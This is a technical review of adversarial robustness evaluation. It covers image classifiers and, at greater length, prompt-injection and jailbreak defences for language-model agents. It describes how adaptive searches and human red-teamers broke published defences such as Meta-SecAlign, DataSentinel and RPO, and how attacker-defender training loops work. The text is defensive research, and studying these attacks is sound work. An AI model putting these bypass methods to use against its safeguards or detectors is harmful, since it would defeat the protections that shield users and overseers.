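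Latorre and colleagues propose a direction that takes ties into account. On CIFAR-10, it improved robustness faster early in training. Ordinary PGD training still did better on networks with some common components, which they say current theory cannot explain.

In practice, PGD usually finds only an approximation of the worst attack, and *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem then does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues argue that the gradient is still correct for an attacker confined to a region where the attack found is the strongest. The guarantee then covers a smaller class of attackers than the developer intended. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes another failure, in which the gradient is zero at a point that is not the maximum, so training stops even though a stronger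 attack exists.

A weak search can also misdirect training, because training can lower the measured loss by making attacks harder for that particular search to find, without making the network more resistant to attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network against a one-step gradient attack. Its accuracy was 90.3 per cent on unaltered images and 95.1 per cent under that attack, but zero under seven steps of PGD.

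### Why a failed search is hard to notice

Anyone can check a successful attack by running it again, but a failed search doesn't prove that no attack exists, because the search may have got stuck.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common the second explanation was. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed robustness against attackers with full access but offered no proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence deprived the search of a useful gradient without removing the attacks. There were three causes, each with a remedy for the attacker:

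- Some defences include an operation, such as rounding, that has no useful derivative. The attacker runs the real defence forwards but calculates the gradient as if a smooth approximation had replaced that operation.
- Some defences change the image or the network at random, so a gradient from one draw can mislead. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws.
- Some defences repeat a calculation so many times that the gradient becomes extremely large or close to zero. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid differentiating through the repetitions.

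With these remedies, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Accuracy fell to 9 per cent or less for the six, not counting any adversarial training their developers had added, and to 55 per cent for the seventh. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training, and one of them, the method of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47 per cent accuracy. Averaging over draws is not a remedy for every randomised defence, however, because Dbouk and Shanbhag found it too weak against mixtures of networks.

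Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of a failing search:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the model do better than attacks with full access.
- Random sampling finds attacks that the gradient search missed.
- Allowing larger changes to the image does not raise the success rate.
- Allowing unlimited changes does not raise it to 100 per cent.

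Most of these signs contradict the rule that enlarging the attacker class cannot lower the worst case. If the measured success rate falls when the attacker gains access, the search must have failed. But a search can also fail without producing any of the signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that researchers had begun using the list as a sufficient test, and argue that it cannot determine whether a defence obfuscates gradients.

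Evaluations improved after 2018 but still missed successful attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then chose 13 defences from leading conferences, almost all with an adaptive evaluation, and got past every one. Most were no more robust than a baseline model. They picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate what share of all published defences would fail.

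These attacks used only known tools and were simpler than the ones the defences' own developers had tried. Some developers had reused an attack built for an earlier defence. Others had maximised a quantity that did not match success, so even a perfect search could fail. Suppose an attacker has to change an image's label and also avoid a detector, and each condition has a score that is positive only when the attacker meets it. Maximising the sum selects scores of 9 and −1 over scores of 2 and 2, although only the second pair is a successful attack. Maximising the lower of the two scores avoids this error.

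Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### Combining several attacks

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which automates as much of the test as possible by running four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that need no tuning, one looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and one uses random search without gradients.

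An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks breaks it. Using several attacks helps because attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different images. If two attacks each break 50 images out of 100 and have 30 in common, together they break 70. Using several also protects against a single search getting stuck, since in the paper's tests some attacks failed badly on certain classifiers, but at least one always worked well.

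The result is still only a lower bound on the supremum, here with the attacker free to choose the best attack for each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{a \in \{a_1,\dots,a_4\}} \text{success}(a,x)\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \text{success}(a,x)\Big].$$

The right-hand side is larger whenever some other attack in the class breaks an image that all four missed. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, allows for this by listing each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack beside its best known accuracy, which may come from a different attack (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022). Bounding the right-hand side from above requires a proof that covers every attack in the class.

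### Searching over text

Text cannot be changed by the tiny amounts that gradient search relies on, and trying every string is infeasible because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{100}$ strings of 20 tokens.

Success is also harder to judge. A program can check whether an image has the wrong label or whether an agent sent a particular email, but judging whether an answer is harmful usually requires another language model. The search also needs a score that shows which failed attempts came close. Nasr and colleagues point out that with only "success" or "failure" as scores, the search becomes random guessing, so in one of their methods a second model rates each attempt from 1 to 10.

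The search may raise the score without finding a stronger attack. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model learned that repeating a string many times made the target more likely to echo it. This raised the score but revealed little about the defence. The researchers therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

They describe four kinds of search, all of which repeatedly propose attacks, score them, select the best and update the method.

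Gradient search treats each token as a list of numbers, calculates which changes to those numbers would help the attack, and switches to nearby real tokens. It tests the resulting strings and keeps the best. It requires full access to the model, and converting the numbers back to tokens makes it unreliable. Nasr and colleagues used it on only one defence.

Reinforcement learning trains a language model to be the attacker. The model proposes an attack, sees the response and the score, and tries again. Training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking model the description of each defence from its paper, and calculated part of the score from the probabilities that the target assigned to its outputs. Against one defence, scores stayed low for some time, then rose sharply once the attacker had found a few partial successes. A tester with a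 smaller budget could have stopped before the rise and reported that the defence held.

Evolutionary search keeps a pool of different kinds of attacks so that it explores more than one idea. A language model rewrites some of them using earlier responses and scores, and the best rewrites replace weaker attacks. The search needs no gradients and can work from the target's text and tool calls alone. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it matters much which evolutionary algorithm is used.

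Human attackers follow the same loop by hand. They can draw on knowledge of how people and organisations write, and can change their whole approach after one surprising response. They are also slow and expensive. Their skill varies widely, so the average result across everyone in an open contest is a poor measure of the strongest attacker.

### *The Attacker Moves Second*

Nasr and colleagues released this study in October 2025 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The defences fall into four groups:

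| Group | Defences | Search methods |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Evolutionary and human; for RPO, reinforcement learning and gradient |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | Reinforcement learning; for Meta SecAlign, evolutionary and human |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Evolutionary and human |
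| Information hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel, MELON | Reinforcement learning for Data Sentinel; evolutionary and human for MELON |

Reinforcement learning reached a 100 per cent success rate against Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defence, and succeeded in every case tested against StruQ. For the defences tested on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with planted injections, the researchers gave the evolutionary search up to 800 queries per scenario. The table below shows some of the results. The attack figures come from 80 selected scenarios, and the benign figures from all of AgentDojo.

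| Defence | Benign tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Static ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Search ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Search ASR, GPT-5 Mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 30 | 100 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 75.3 | 28 | 99 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73.2 | 21 | 95 | 69 |
| PromptGuard | 72.2 | 26 | 94 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 58.8 | 28 | 90 | 56 |
| Protect AI | 39.2 | 15 | 90 | 81 |
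| PIGuard | 39.2 | 0 | 71 | 49 |

On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, even with no defence, while the search succeeded in 47 to 81 per cent of scenarios. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard was the hardest defence to break, but it lowered the agent's completion rate on benign tasks by 35 points. If a defence may lower that rate by at most 5 points, the only feasible defences in the table are Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and PromptGuard, and the search got past each at least 94 per cent of the time.

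The reported success rate of above 90 per cent does not hold for every model. Nasr and colleagues also conclude that the prompt-based defences add no robustness. The results on Gemini 2.5 Pro are consistent with this, but on GPT-5 Mini the search succeeded in 47 per cent of scenarios with Spotlighting and 75 per cent without it. That gap is hard to attribute to chance. Spotlighting may have removed some attacks or only made them harder for this search to find. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger search budget would also produce high success rates on GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

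More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes in the human contest. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but did not know which defences might be in place, so they were iterative-adaptive attackers but not defence-adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues report that the participants beat every challenge.

The human contest and the evolutionary search shared 29 scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in each of them, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent, but this compares the best result from up to several hundred people with a single run of the search. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. These results are strong evidence that people collectively find attacks that one automated run misses, but weak evidence that a skilled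 person beats the search. Several independent runs of the search might have closed much of the gap.

The contest's success rates are far lower when counted by submission instead of by challenge. In one challenge, which used Prompt Sandwiching to defend a version of GPT-5 Mini, only 0.2 per cent of submissions succeeded, but that was enough to beat the challenge. The paper gives a rate of 0.0 per cent for three combinations of model and defence, which seems to conflict with the claim that participants beat every challenge. Rounding could explain this if there was one success in more than 2,000 submissions, but the paper does not address the discrepancy.

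Nasr and colleagues chose the search they expected to work best against each defence. This is reasonable for showing that a defence can fail, because a real attacker would also choose the most promising method. But because both the searches and the tests differed, readers cannot use the headline rates to rank the 12 defences. The automatic check in the human contest also sometimes gave the wrong verdict, so human judges reviewed submissions when participants appealed.

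The study also left out defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted data. In most of the chosen scenarios, an injection could not have changed such a plan, so the attack would have failed by design. The results therefore give no reason to expect CaMeL to fail in the same way. Nasr and colleagues criticise these defences for suiting only some tasks and noticeably reducing usefulness. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol for testing CaMeL and similar defences on AgentDojo, with an attacker who knows the security policy and optimises the attack against it.

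### Adaptive tests in 2026

Other researchers have since applied the same approach to different defences. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) tests a layered defence for systems that look up documents before answering. The defence cut the success rate of planted false documents from 79 to 1 per cent against an attacker who did not adapt, and the first layer accounted for all of the reduction. When an adaptive attacker simply left out an opening line from each document, the first layer blocked none of the 500 documents in any collection, and the other layers gave no protection.

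*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) re-tests published jailbreak defences with a search that targets the quantity each defence computes. The researchers report that they could not build an adaptive attack against one defence within their budget. Without that disclosure, a reader could mistake a low attack success rate for evidence of robustness.

Adaptation does not always defeat a defence. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), researchers built attacks on an unguarded agent, then repeated the same search against their finished guard. The guard lowered attack success in all six risk categories, from 43.3 to 8.3 per cent in the best case and from 53.3 to 43.3 per cent in the worst. However, the attacker had only three rounds of refinement.

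*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tailors its attacks to each defence and allows up to 10 rounds. Budgets of this size may be too small. In the AgentDojo scenarios where Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was at least 13 for every pairing of model and defence, and reached 110 for one. Stopping after 10 queries would have missed at least half of the attacks the search eventually found.

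## Can a defence be trained against its worst attacker?

Once a search finds attacks that work, the developer can train the defence on them and search again. For image classifiers, Mądry and colleagues run a short search inside every training step. Searches against language models take much longer, so developers usually alternate between rounds of searching and rounds of training.

### The alternating loop

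A round has four steps:

1. Hold the defence fixed and search for attacks that succeed against it.
2. Add these attacks to the collection from earlier rounds, and mix in benign examples.
3. Update the defence so that it resists the attacks and still does what honest users ask. Reject any update whose benign loss exceeds ε. (Many published methods use a penalty or a reward for finished tasks instead.)
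4. Search again. Stop when the search finds nothing stronger than the attacks in the collection, or when the budget runs out.

In the invented table of four defences at ε = 5, the filter looks best to a developer who starts with only the static attacker, because its ASR is 2 per cent. The search then finds the fully informed attacker, who succeeds 90 per cent of the time against the filter. With both attackers in the collection, the hardened model is best, with a worst-case ASR of 60 per cent. The next search finds no attacker who exceeds 60 per cent against the hardened model, so the loop stops at the right answer.

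This works for any finite list of attacks if both steps are exact. Let $\mathcal{A}_k$ be the attacks collected by round *k*, and let $d_k$ be the best feasible defence against them. Then

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_k} \mathrm{ASR}(d_k,a) \;\le\; \min_{d \text{ feasible}} \; \sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathrm{ASR}(d,a) \;\le\; \sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathrm{ASR}(d_k,a).$$

The left-hand inequality holds because a smaller set of attackers cannot raise the value of the problem. The right-hand inequality holds because $d_k$ is one of the feasible defences. When an exact search finds no stronger attack, the two bounds are equal and $d_k$ is optimal.

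With neural networks, training may miss the best defence, so the left-hand inequality may not hold. A search may also miss the best attack, so its result can fall below the right-hand value. Suppose the first search in the example finds only the query-based attacker. The loop still moves to the hardened model, but a second search of the same quality finds a worst case of 30 per cent when the true one is 60.

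Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, describe the usual procedure for language models in similar terms. The developer trains an attacker model, trains the defender on the attacker's prompts, and repeats until some stopping rule applies. They warn that this alternation can be inefficient and unstable.

### Cycling, forgetting and overfitting

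A training loop that discards old attacks may never converge. In Meunier and colleagues' example with two classifiers, a defender who trains only on the latest attack switches classifiers each time. The error rate falls to 50 per cent after each switch, then returns to 100 per cent when the attacker moves the middle points the other way.

Taking small training steps does not prevent cycling. Suppose the attacker's gain is the product *uv*, where the defender controls *u* and the attacker controls *v*. Neither can gain by moving away from *u* = *v* = 0. If both follow their gradients at the same time with step size η, then

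$$u_{t+1} = u_t - \eta v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + \eta u_t,$$

and $u^2 + v^2$ grows by a factor of $1 + \eta^2$ at every step. With η = 0.1, the distance from the solution doubles about every 140 steps.

In 1951, George Brown proposed fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past moves. In a finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the two averages approach an optimal pair of mixed strategies, but the latest strategies may keep switching. To benefit from this result, a developer has to deploy a random mixture of past defences, though most deploy only the last one.

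Training can also make a model forget earlier defences. The same parameters produce all of its answers, so an update that fixes the newest weakness can reopen an old one. The usual remedy is to keep old attacks, or old versions of the attacker, in training. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CoER* while training an attacker and a defender together on prompt injection. Without past opponents, the attacker succeeded in 338 of 1,187 test cases. When both sides also trained against past versions of each other, it succeeded in 313. The difference is small and comes from one training run of each kind. Past opponents seem to have helped the attacker more, since its success rate against the original, untrained model rose from 57.4 to 65.7 per cent.

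A defender overfits when it learns to resist one attacker's methods and little else. For example, the image classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained on one-step attacks failed completely against seven-step attacks. With language models, the attacker's own training can cause the same problem, because rewarding the attacker for every success gives it no incentive to find a second method once the first one works.

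*PIPETTE* tests whether training against a stronger attacker gives a better defence, using RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both train the attacking model by reinforcement learning. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith found a successful injection for 69 per cent of 560 training tasks and RL-Hammer for 33 per cent. However, after the defender was trained by reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, the most successful of three other attacks had a success rate of 47.5 per cent, compared with 27.5 per cent after the same training on RL-Hammer's attacks. The researchers attribute this to both attackers settling on a few strategies and repeatedly rewording them, so thousands of examples may repair only one weakness.

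The test had only 40 tasks, so these rates correspond to 19 and 11 successes. In the other three comparisons, which changed the model or the defender's training method, the results for the two datasets differed by at most two tasks, and one comparison favoured PISmith. The results support the claim that finding more attacks does not guarantee a better defence, but there are too few to establish which dataset is better.

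### How hard the problem is in theory

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2021) proved in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* that these difficulties are partly inherent in the problem. They showed that, without assuming the convexity and concavity that make min-max problems tractable, deciding whether even an approximate equilibrium exists is NP-hard for smooth functions with linear constraints.

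A weaker goal is to find an approximate local min-max point, where neither player can gain much by making a small move. If the moves are small enough relative to the accuracy required, such a point always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete. This makes the task as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

A further result holds without any unproved assumption about computation. If an algorithm can learn about the function only by asking for its value and gradient at chosen points, the number of queries it needs in the worst case grows exponentially in at least one of four quantities: the number of variables, the accuracy required, how sharply the function can change, and how sharply its gradient can change. Ordinary minimisation is far easier, since projected gradient descent finds the corresponding kind of point in a number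 of steps that grows only in proportion to the accuracy required and one measure of smoothness.

These theorems apply to the hardest functions in a broad class, so training may still work well on the functions that arise in practice. The proof also relies on constraints that tie the two players' choices together, whereas the loss limit ε restricts only the defender, so the theorems do not settle how hard the constrained minimax problem is. They do rule out a general guarantee for alternating gradient steps on the problems they cover. Even a local min-max point would give a language model limited protection, because it covers only small changes to the attack, and an attacker who writes text can try a different approach.

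### Two minimax defences and their later tests

Zhou, Li and Wang (2024) stated a minimax objective for jailbreaks in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*. Their defence, RPO, is a short string of tokens that the operator adds to each prompt. The outer problem is to choose the string that best preserves refusals, and the inner problem is to choose the most damaging change to the harmful request. Zhou and colleagues reported attack success of 6 per cent on GPT-4 and 0 per cent on Llama-2. Nasr and colleagues later attacked RPO with reinforcement learning and gradient search, and reached attack success of 96 to 98 per cent. Their setup was different, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

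The objective had the right form, since it minimised the damage from the worst change to the prompt. The weakness was the class of attackers that training covered. The defensive string was optimised against known jailbreaks, with the inner step picking the most damaging one from a collection. Nasr and colleagues' attackers wrote new prompts for a system that already had the string in place.

DataSentinel, by Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), is a detector for prompt injection. It gives a separate model a secret word to repeat, followed by the text to be checked, with an instruction to ignore that text. If the model fails to repeat the word, an instruction in the text has probably interfered, and the detector flags the text. An attacker therefore needs an injection that hijacks the agent but still lets the detector's model repeat the word. The inner step of training searches for such injections.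 The outer step trains the model to omit the word when they are present, but still repeat it when the text is clean, to keep false positives low.

An attacker that Nasr and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning later bypassed DataSentinel in every case they tried. DataSentinel's objective already included attackers who adapt to the detector, so the inner search most likely failed to find the kind of injection that the learned attacker found. A developer can check this by running the original search against the finished detector. If that search fails where another succeeds, it was too weak. If it still succeeds, the detector failed to learn from the attacks used in its training.

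DataSentinel also did poorly on fixed attacks against agents, a different setting from the one Liu and colleagues developed it for. In *PIPETTE*'s test on AgentDojo, it lowered average attack success only from 33.3 to 23.4 per cent on Qwen3-4B and from 13.5 to 11.9 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. The agent's completion rate on benign tasks fell by 4 and 6 points respectively, so a defender limited to ε = 2 could not have used DataSentinel on either model.

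The objective can also be wrong. Paulus and colleagues argue that an attacker rewarded for any bad answer would learn to confuse the model into writing nonsense. A defender trained against it would get good at staying coherent but gain little resistance to harmful requests.

### Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD

Meta-SecAlign trains on fixed, hand-designed injections instead of searching for attacks during training. It shows the model two answers to each injected input, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the injection, and raises the probability of the first relative to the second. Its reported attack success rate on AgentDojo was about 2 per cent, but Nasr and colleagues' search raised it to 96 per cent. The attacker class used in training was too narrow because it consisted of a few fixed patterns.

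Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, suspected a different weakness. Models often do the user's task and then obey the injection as well. A method that judges the answer as a whole cannot tell the model which part was wrong. SecOPD therefore scores every token $z_t$ of the answer:

$$A_t = \log \pi_0(z_t \mid \text{clean input}, z_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid \text{injected input}, z_{<t}).$$

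Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, which generates its answer from the input with the injection. $\pi_0$ is the original model, which assigns probabilities to the same tokens given the input without the injection. Training makes tokens with a positive score more likely and tokens with a negative score less likely. If the model in training gives the first word of an injected sentence a probability of 0.5 and the original model gives it 0.001, the score is about −6.2. If both models give a word in the honest answer the same probability, its score is 0.

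Peng and colleagues trained three defended versions of Qwen3.6-27B on 19,000 examples from a public set of instructions. They trained one with Meta-SecAlign, one with SecOPD, and one with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which a judge model gives each answer a single score for whether it obeyed the injection. They then used PISmith to train a new attacker against each version. Each attacker had ten attempts at each of 1,024 test examples and succeeded on an example if any attempt worked. Two judge models each had to confirm a success three times, so all the rates may leave out some real successes.

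| Model | ASR, fixed attacks on text tasks (%) | ASR, newly trained attacker (%) | ASR, fixed attack on AgentDojo (%) | Benign AgentDojo tasks completed (%) | Average of seven benign tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.4 | 97.9 | 26.7 | 92.8 | 88.1 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9 | 94.0 | 5.5 | 92.8 | 88.5 |
| GRPO | 15.0 | 61.2 | 0.7 | 82.5 | 83.1 |
| SecOPD | 1.3 | 9.0 | 4.7 | 90.7 | 88.1 |

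If a defence may lose at most 5 points on AgentDojo, GRPO is ruled out because it loses 10.3, and SecOPD has by far the lowest ASR against a trained attacker. If the limit is 2 points, SecOPD narrowly misses it by losing 2.1, or two tasks out of 97. Only Meta-SecAlign then meets the limit, and its ASR is 94.0.

SecOPD, like Meta-SecAlign, learned only from simple fixed injections, so the fall from 94.0 to 9.0 per cent came from a better outer step, without any inner search. The comparison is strong evidence that the new outer step helped, because the model, data source and method of attack were the same. But it covers less than the word "agent" suggests. In the text tasks, a typical injection asked the model to add a harmless sentence to its answer. On AgentDojo, where the attacker wants a tool call, Peng and colleagues ran only a fixed attack, and SecOPD beat Meta-SecAlign by 0.8 points.

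*PIPETTE* fills part of this gap. On 40 AgentDojo tasks, its two searches succeeded against SecOPD 15 and 30 per cent of the time, compared with 40 and 70 per cent against the undefended model. The defended agent completed 84.5 per cent of 97 benign tasks and the undefended one 93.8 per cent, a loss of nine tasks, whereas Peng and colleagues had measured a loss of two. If benign loss is limited to 5 percentage points, SecOPD is feasible in Peng and colleagues' test but not in *PIPETTE*'s.

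### Three methods that train against a learning attacker

AdvGame, the method of Paulus and colleagues, trains two separate models, an attacker and a defender, continuously instead of in rounds. The attacker rewrites each request without changing its meaning, trying to make the defender comply with harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. Both models then update. A judge model compares answers in pairs, because language models are better at choosing between two answers than at giving consistent scores.

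Paulus and colleagues also derive a unique equilibrium for an idealised version of this game. They treat each prompt separately and conclude that the defender's best answer does not depend on the attacker. But they assume the defender knows the original request and whether it was harmful, while the real defender sees only the rewritten prompt. If harmful and harmless requests can lead to the same prompt, the best answer depends on how often each does, which in turn depends on the attacker.

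Paulus and colleagues tested AdvGame against PAIR and TAP, which use a language model to rewrite prompts, and against GCG, a gradient search that usually produces unreadable strings. They deliberately kept the training attacker close to readable text because they think filters should handle unreadable text. On Qwen2.5-7B, the main version of AdvGame lowered the success rate of PAIR from 45.0 to 7.2 per cent, of TAP from 48.8 to 10.0, and of GCG from 61.6 to 25.3.

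The effect on compliance with benign prompts varied greatly with the model and the test set. The same version of AdvGame lowered compliance with the benign prompts in WildJailbreak from 100 to 94.4 per cent on Qwen, but from 98.8 to 69.9 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the Llama model's compliance rose from 84.4 to 88.0 per cent. Another version of the Llama model held GCG's success rate to 9.4 per cent, but complied with fewer than half of the benign WildJailbreak prompts.

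Zhang and colleagues train an attacker that can place several injections during one task and revise each after seeing what the agent did. Their defender earns 1 for finishing the task safely, −0.2 for failing it without being compromised, and −1 if the attack succeeds. The expected reward is therefore

$$1.2 \times P(\text{safe completion}) - 0.8 \times \mathrm{ASR} - 0.2,$$

which is a fixed exchange rate between security and usefulness in attacked sessions. It has no limit ε, although clean tasks also appear in training.

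CoER begins by training the attacker on 3,995 successful attacks written by stronger models. The attacker and defender, both based on Qwen3.5-9B, then learn together. Half of their matches pair a current model with a past version of its opponent, 40 per cent pair the two current models, and the rest use fixed attacks. Finally, the defender imitates 5,760 runs in which two stronger models completed tasks safely. In most of these runs, saved attackers tried to mislead the stronger models.

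| CoER's defender | ASR, saved attacker from joint training (%) | ASR, GPT-5.4 as attacker (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.3 | 37.4 |
| After joint training | 25.8 | 15.8 |
| After imitation | 0.2 | 14.1 |

The last stage almost eliminated the saved attacker's successes, but GPT-5.4's success rate fell by only 1.7 points (16 of 949 cases), which could be chance. The two columns cover different tasks and attack goals, and GPT-5.4 could revise each attack at most once. Still, the results suggest that much of the last stage's gain was specific to attackers like those that helped produce its training data.

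Zhang and colleagues ran a controlled comparison to separate the sources of this gain. When the untrained defender learned to imitate the stronger models under fixed attacks, the attack success rate was 15.0 per cent. Using the saved attackers' attacks instead lowered it to 6.0 per cent, and also starting from the jointly trained defender lowered it to 0.25 per cent. Searched attacks were therefore better training data than fixed ones, at least against an attacker from the same family.

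They also froze the finished defender and continued training an attacker against it, whose success rate peaked at 0.59 per cent. This is closer to a real inner search than a test with a saved attacker, but the attacker began from a saved version that succeeded in only 0.36 per cent of runs. Reinforcement learning gets little signal from so few successes, so the peak may be low because the attacker never really began to learn. Repeated attempts had a larger effect than this further training. Eight attempts by saved attackers raised the share of cases compromised at least once from 0.25 to 5.0 per cent.

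CoER's average benign performance rose slightly, from 77.9 to 80.5 per cent. In a separate test, however, the agent completed 11 of 16 benign banking tasks, down from 15 before training. Gains on shopping and GitHub tasks kept the overall average unchanged, so a bank with a 5-point limit could not rely on that average.

*PIPETTE* goes through the loop only once. It trains an attacker against the original model, collects every injection that works, and then trains the defender on the collection. To keep the attacker from repeating itself, the method builds a dictionary of known strategies and adds the reward

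$$r_{\text{cov}} = \text{success} \times (1 - \text{ES}),$$

where ES, between 0 and 1, is a language model's rating of how well known strategies explain the new injection. A successful attack with an ES of 0.9 earns 0.1, and one with an ES of 0.2 earns 0.8. Multiplying by success means that a strange but useless injection earns nothing. The method rebuilds the dictionary regularly and keeps old strategies in it, so the attacker cannot collect the reward again by returning to them.

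When the researchers repeated the earlier comparison with this attacker's injections, the highest ASR fell in all four settings, to between 2.5 and 20 per cent. The datasets also differed in size, so variety may not explain the whole improvement. The full method then teaches the defender to check whether retrieved text contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. Like SecOPD, it also scores individual tokens, but it does so by comparing how likely each token is when the model is told to ignore the injection with how likely it is when the model is told to obey it.

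The two test searches, TAP and a genetic search, ran up to about 250 attempts per task on each finished model. The genetic search was the stronger, and its success rate fell from 17.5 to 2.5 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B, from 70 to 5 per cent on Qwen3.6-27B, and from 92.5 to 10 per cent on GPT-OSS-20B. Small models with 4 billion parameters wrote and judged the attacks without any instructions about the defence. An attacker who knew about the defender's two checks could try to make the injected action look like part of the user's request.

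The following table compares the three methods.

| | Paulus and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | *PIPETTE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training attacker | Learns alongside the defender; writes readable jailbreaks | Learns alongside the defender and its past versions; revises injections during a task | Learns against the original model; earns more for new strategies |
| Was the test attacker trained afresh? | No, but three searches ran anew on each model | Not from scratch; one test continued training a saved attacker | No, but two searches ran anew on each model |
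| Benign loss | 6 points on Qwen and 29 on Llama with one set of prompts; a gain on Llama with another | None on average; 25 points on banking tasks in a separate test | At most about 1 point on four models |
| ASR after training | 7 to 13 per cent under PAIR and TAP; 24 to 25 under GCG | 0.2 per cent with a saved attacker; 14.1 with GPT-5.4 | 0 to 10 per cent |

The methods cannot be ranked by these rates, because AdvGame defends against jailbreaks while the other two defend against injections, and each group chose its own models, tasks and attackers.

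### Do the gains carry over to new attackers?

The defenders learned to resist more than the attacks they saw in training. AdvGame more than halved GCG's success on Qwen, although its training attacker never produced such strings. *PIPETTE*'s defenders trained on one set of agent tasks and resisted searches on another. SecOPD has the strongest result, because each of its defences faced an attacker trained specifically against it, and the gap between 94.0 and 9.0 per cent is far too large to be due to chance.

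In each case, however, attacks succeeded more often when the attacker was less like the ones in training or in the original test. The success rate against SecOPD was 9.0 per cent under PISmith and 30 per cent under the genetic search. Against CoER, it was 0.2 per cent under the saved attacker and 14.1 per cent under GPT-5.4. Against AdvGame on Qwen, it was 7.2 per cent under PAIR and 25.3 per cent under GCG. The tasks also changed in the first two cases, so the attacker may not account for the whole difference. The rise from 2 to 96 per cent against Meta-SecAlign is an extreme case of the same pattern. Nobody has yet tested the three newest injection defences against a search as large as the one that broke Meta-SecAlign.

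On Qwen3.6-27B, the evidence favours SecOPD over Meta-SecAlign if the developer can accept SecOPD's loss of performance on benign tasks, because every attack that Peng and colleagues ran succeeded less often against it. However, the evidence does not support planning for a worst-case attack success rate of 9 per cent. Peng and colleagues expect that stronger attacks may break their model, and a search driven by a 4-billion-parameter attacker has already succeeded on 12 of 40 agent tasks.

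## Can the true worst case be bounded from above?

A search for attacks bounds the supremum only from below. A certificate is a proof that no attacker in the class exceeds a given success rate, so it bounds the supremum from above. Together they confine the true worst case to a range:

$$\text{success of the best attack found} \;\le\; \sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathrm{ASR}(d,a) \;\le\; \text{certified bound}.$$

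Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images correctly when nobody attacks it. A search finds allowed changes that make it mislabel 400 of them, and a verifier proves that no allowed change can do so for another 450. The worst-case attack success rate is then between 40 and 55 per cent, and its exact value depends on the 150 undecided images.

Researchers usually report these bounds as accuracies. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives each network's certified accuracy, the share of images for which a verifier proves robustness, next to its accuracy under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack accuracy cannot be lower than the certified accuracy unless the verifier contains an error or the attack went outside the allowed set.

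### Checking every case exactly

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Once we fix which ReLUs pass their input on and which output 0, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can decide whether any allowed input gives a wrong answer. But a network with *n* ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ such combinations, which for 300 ReLUs is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

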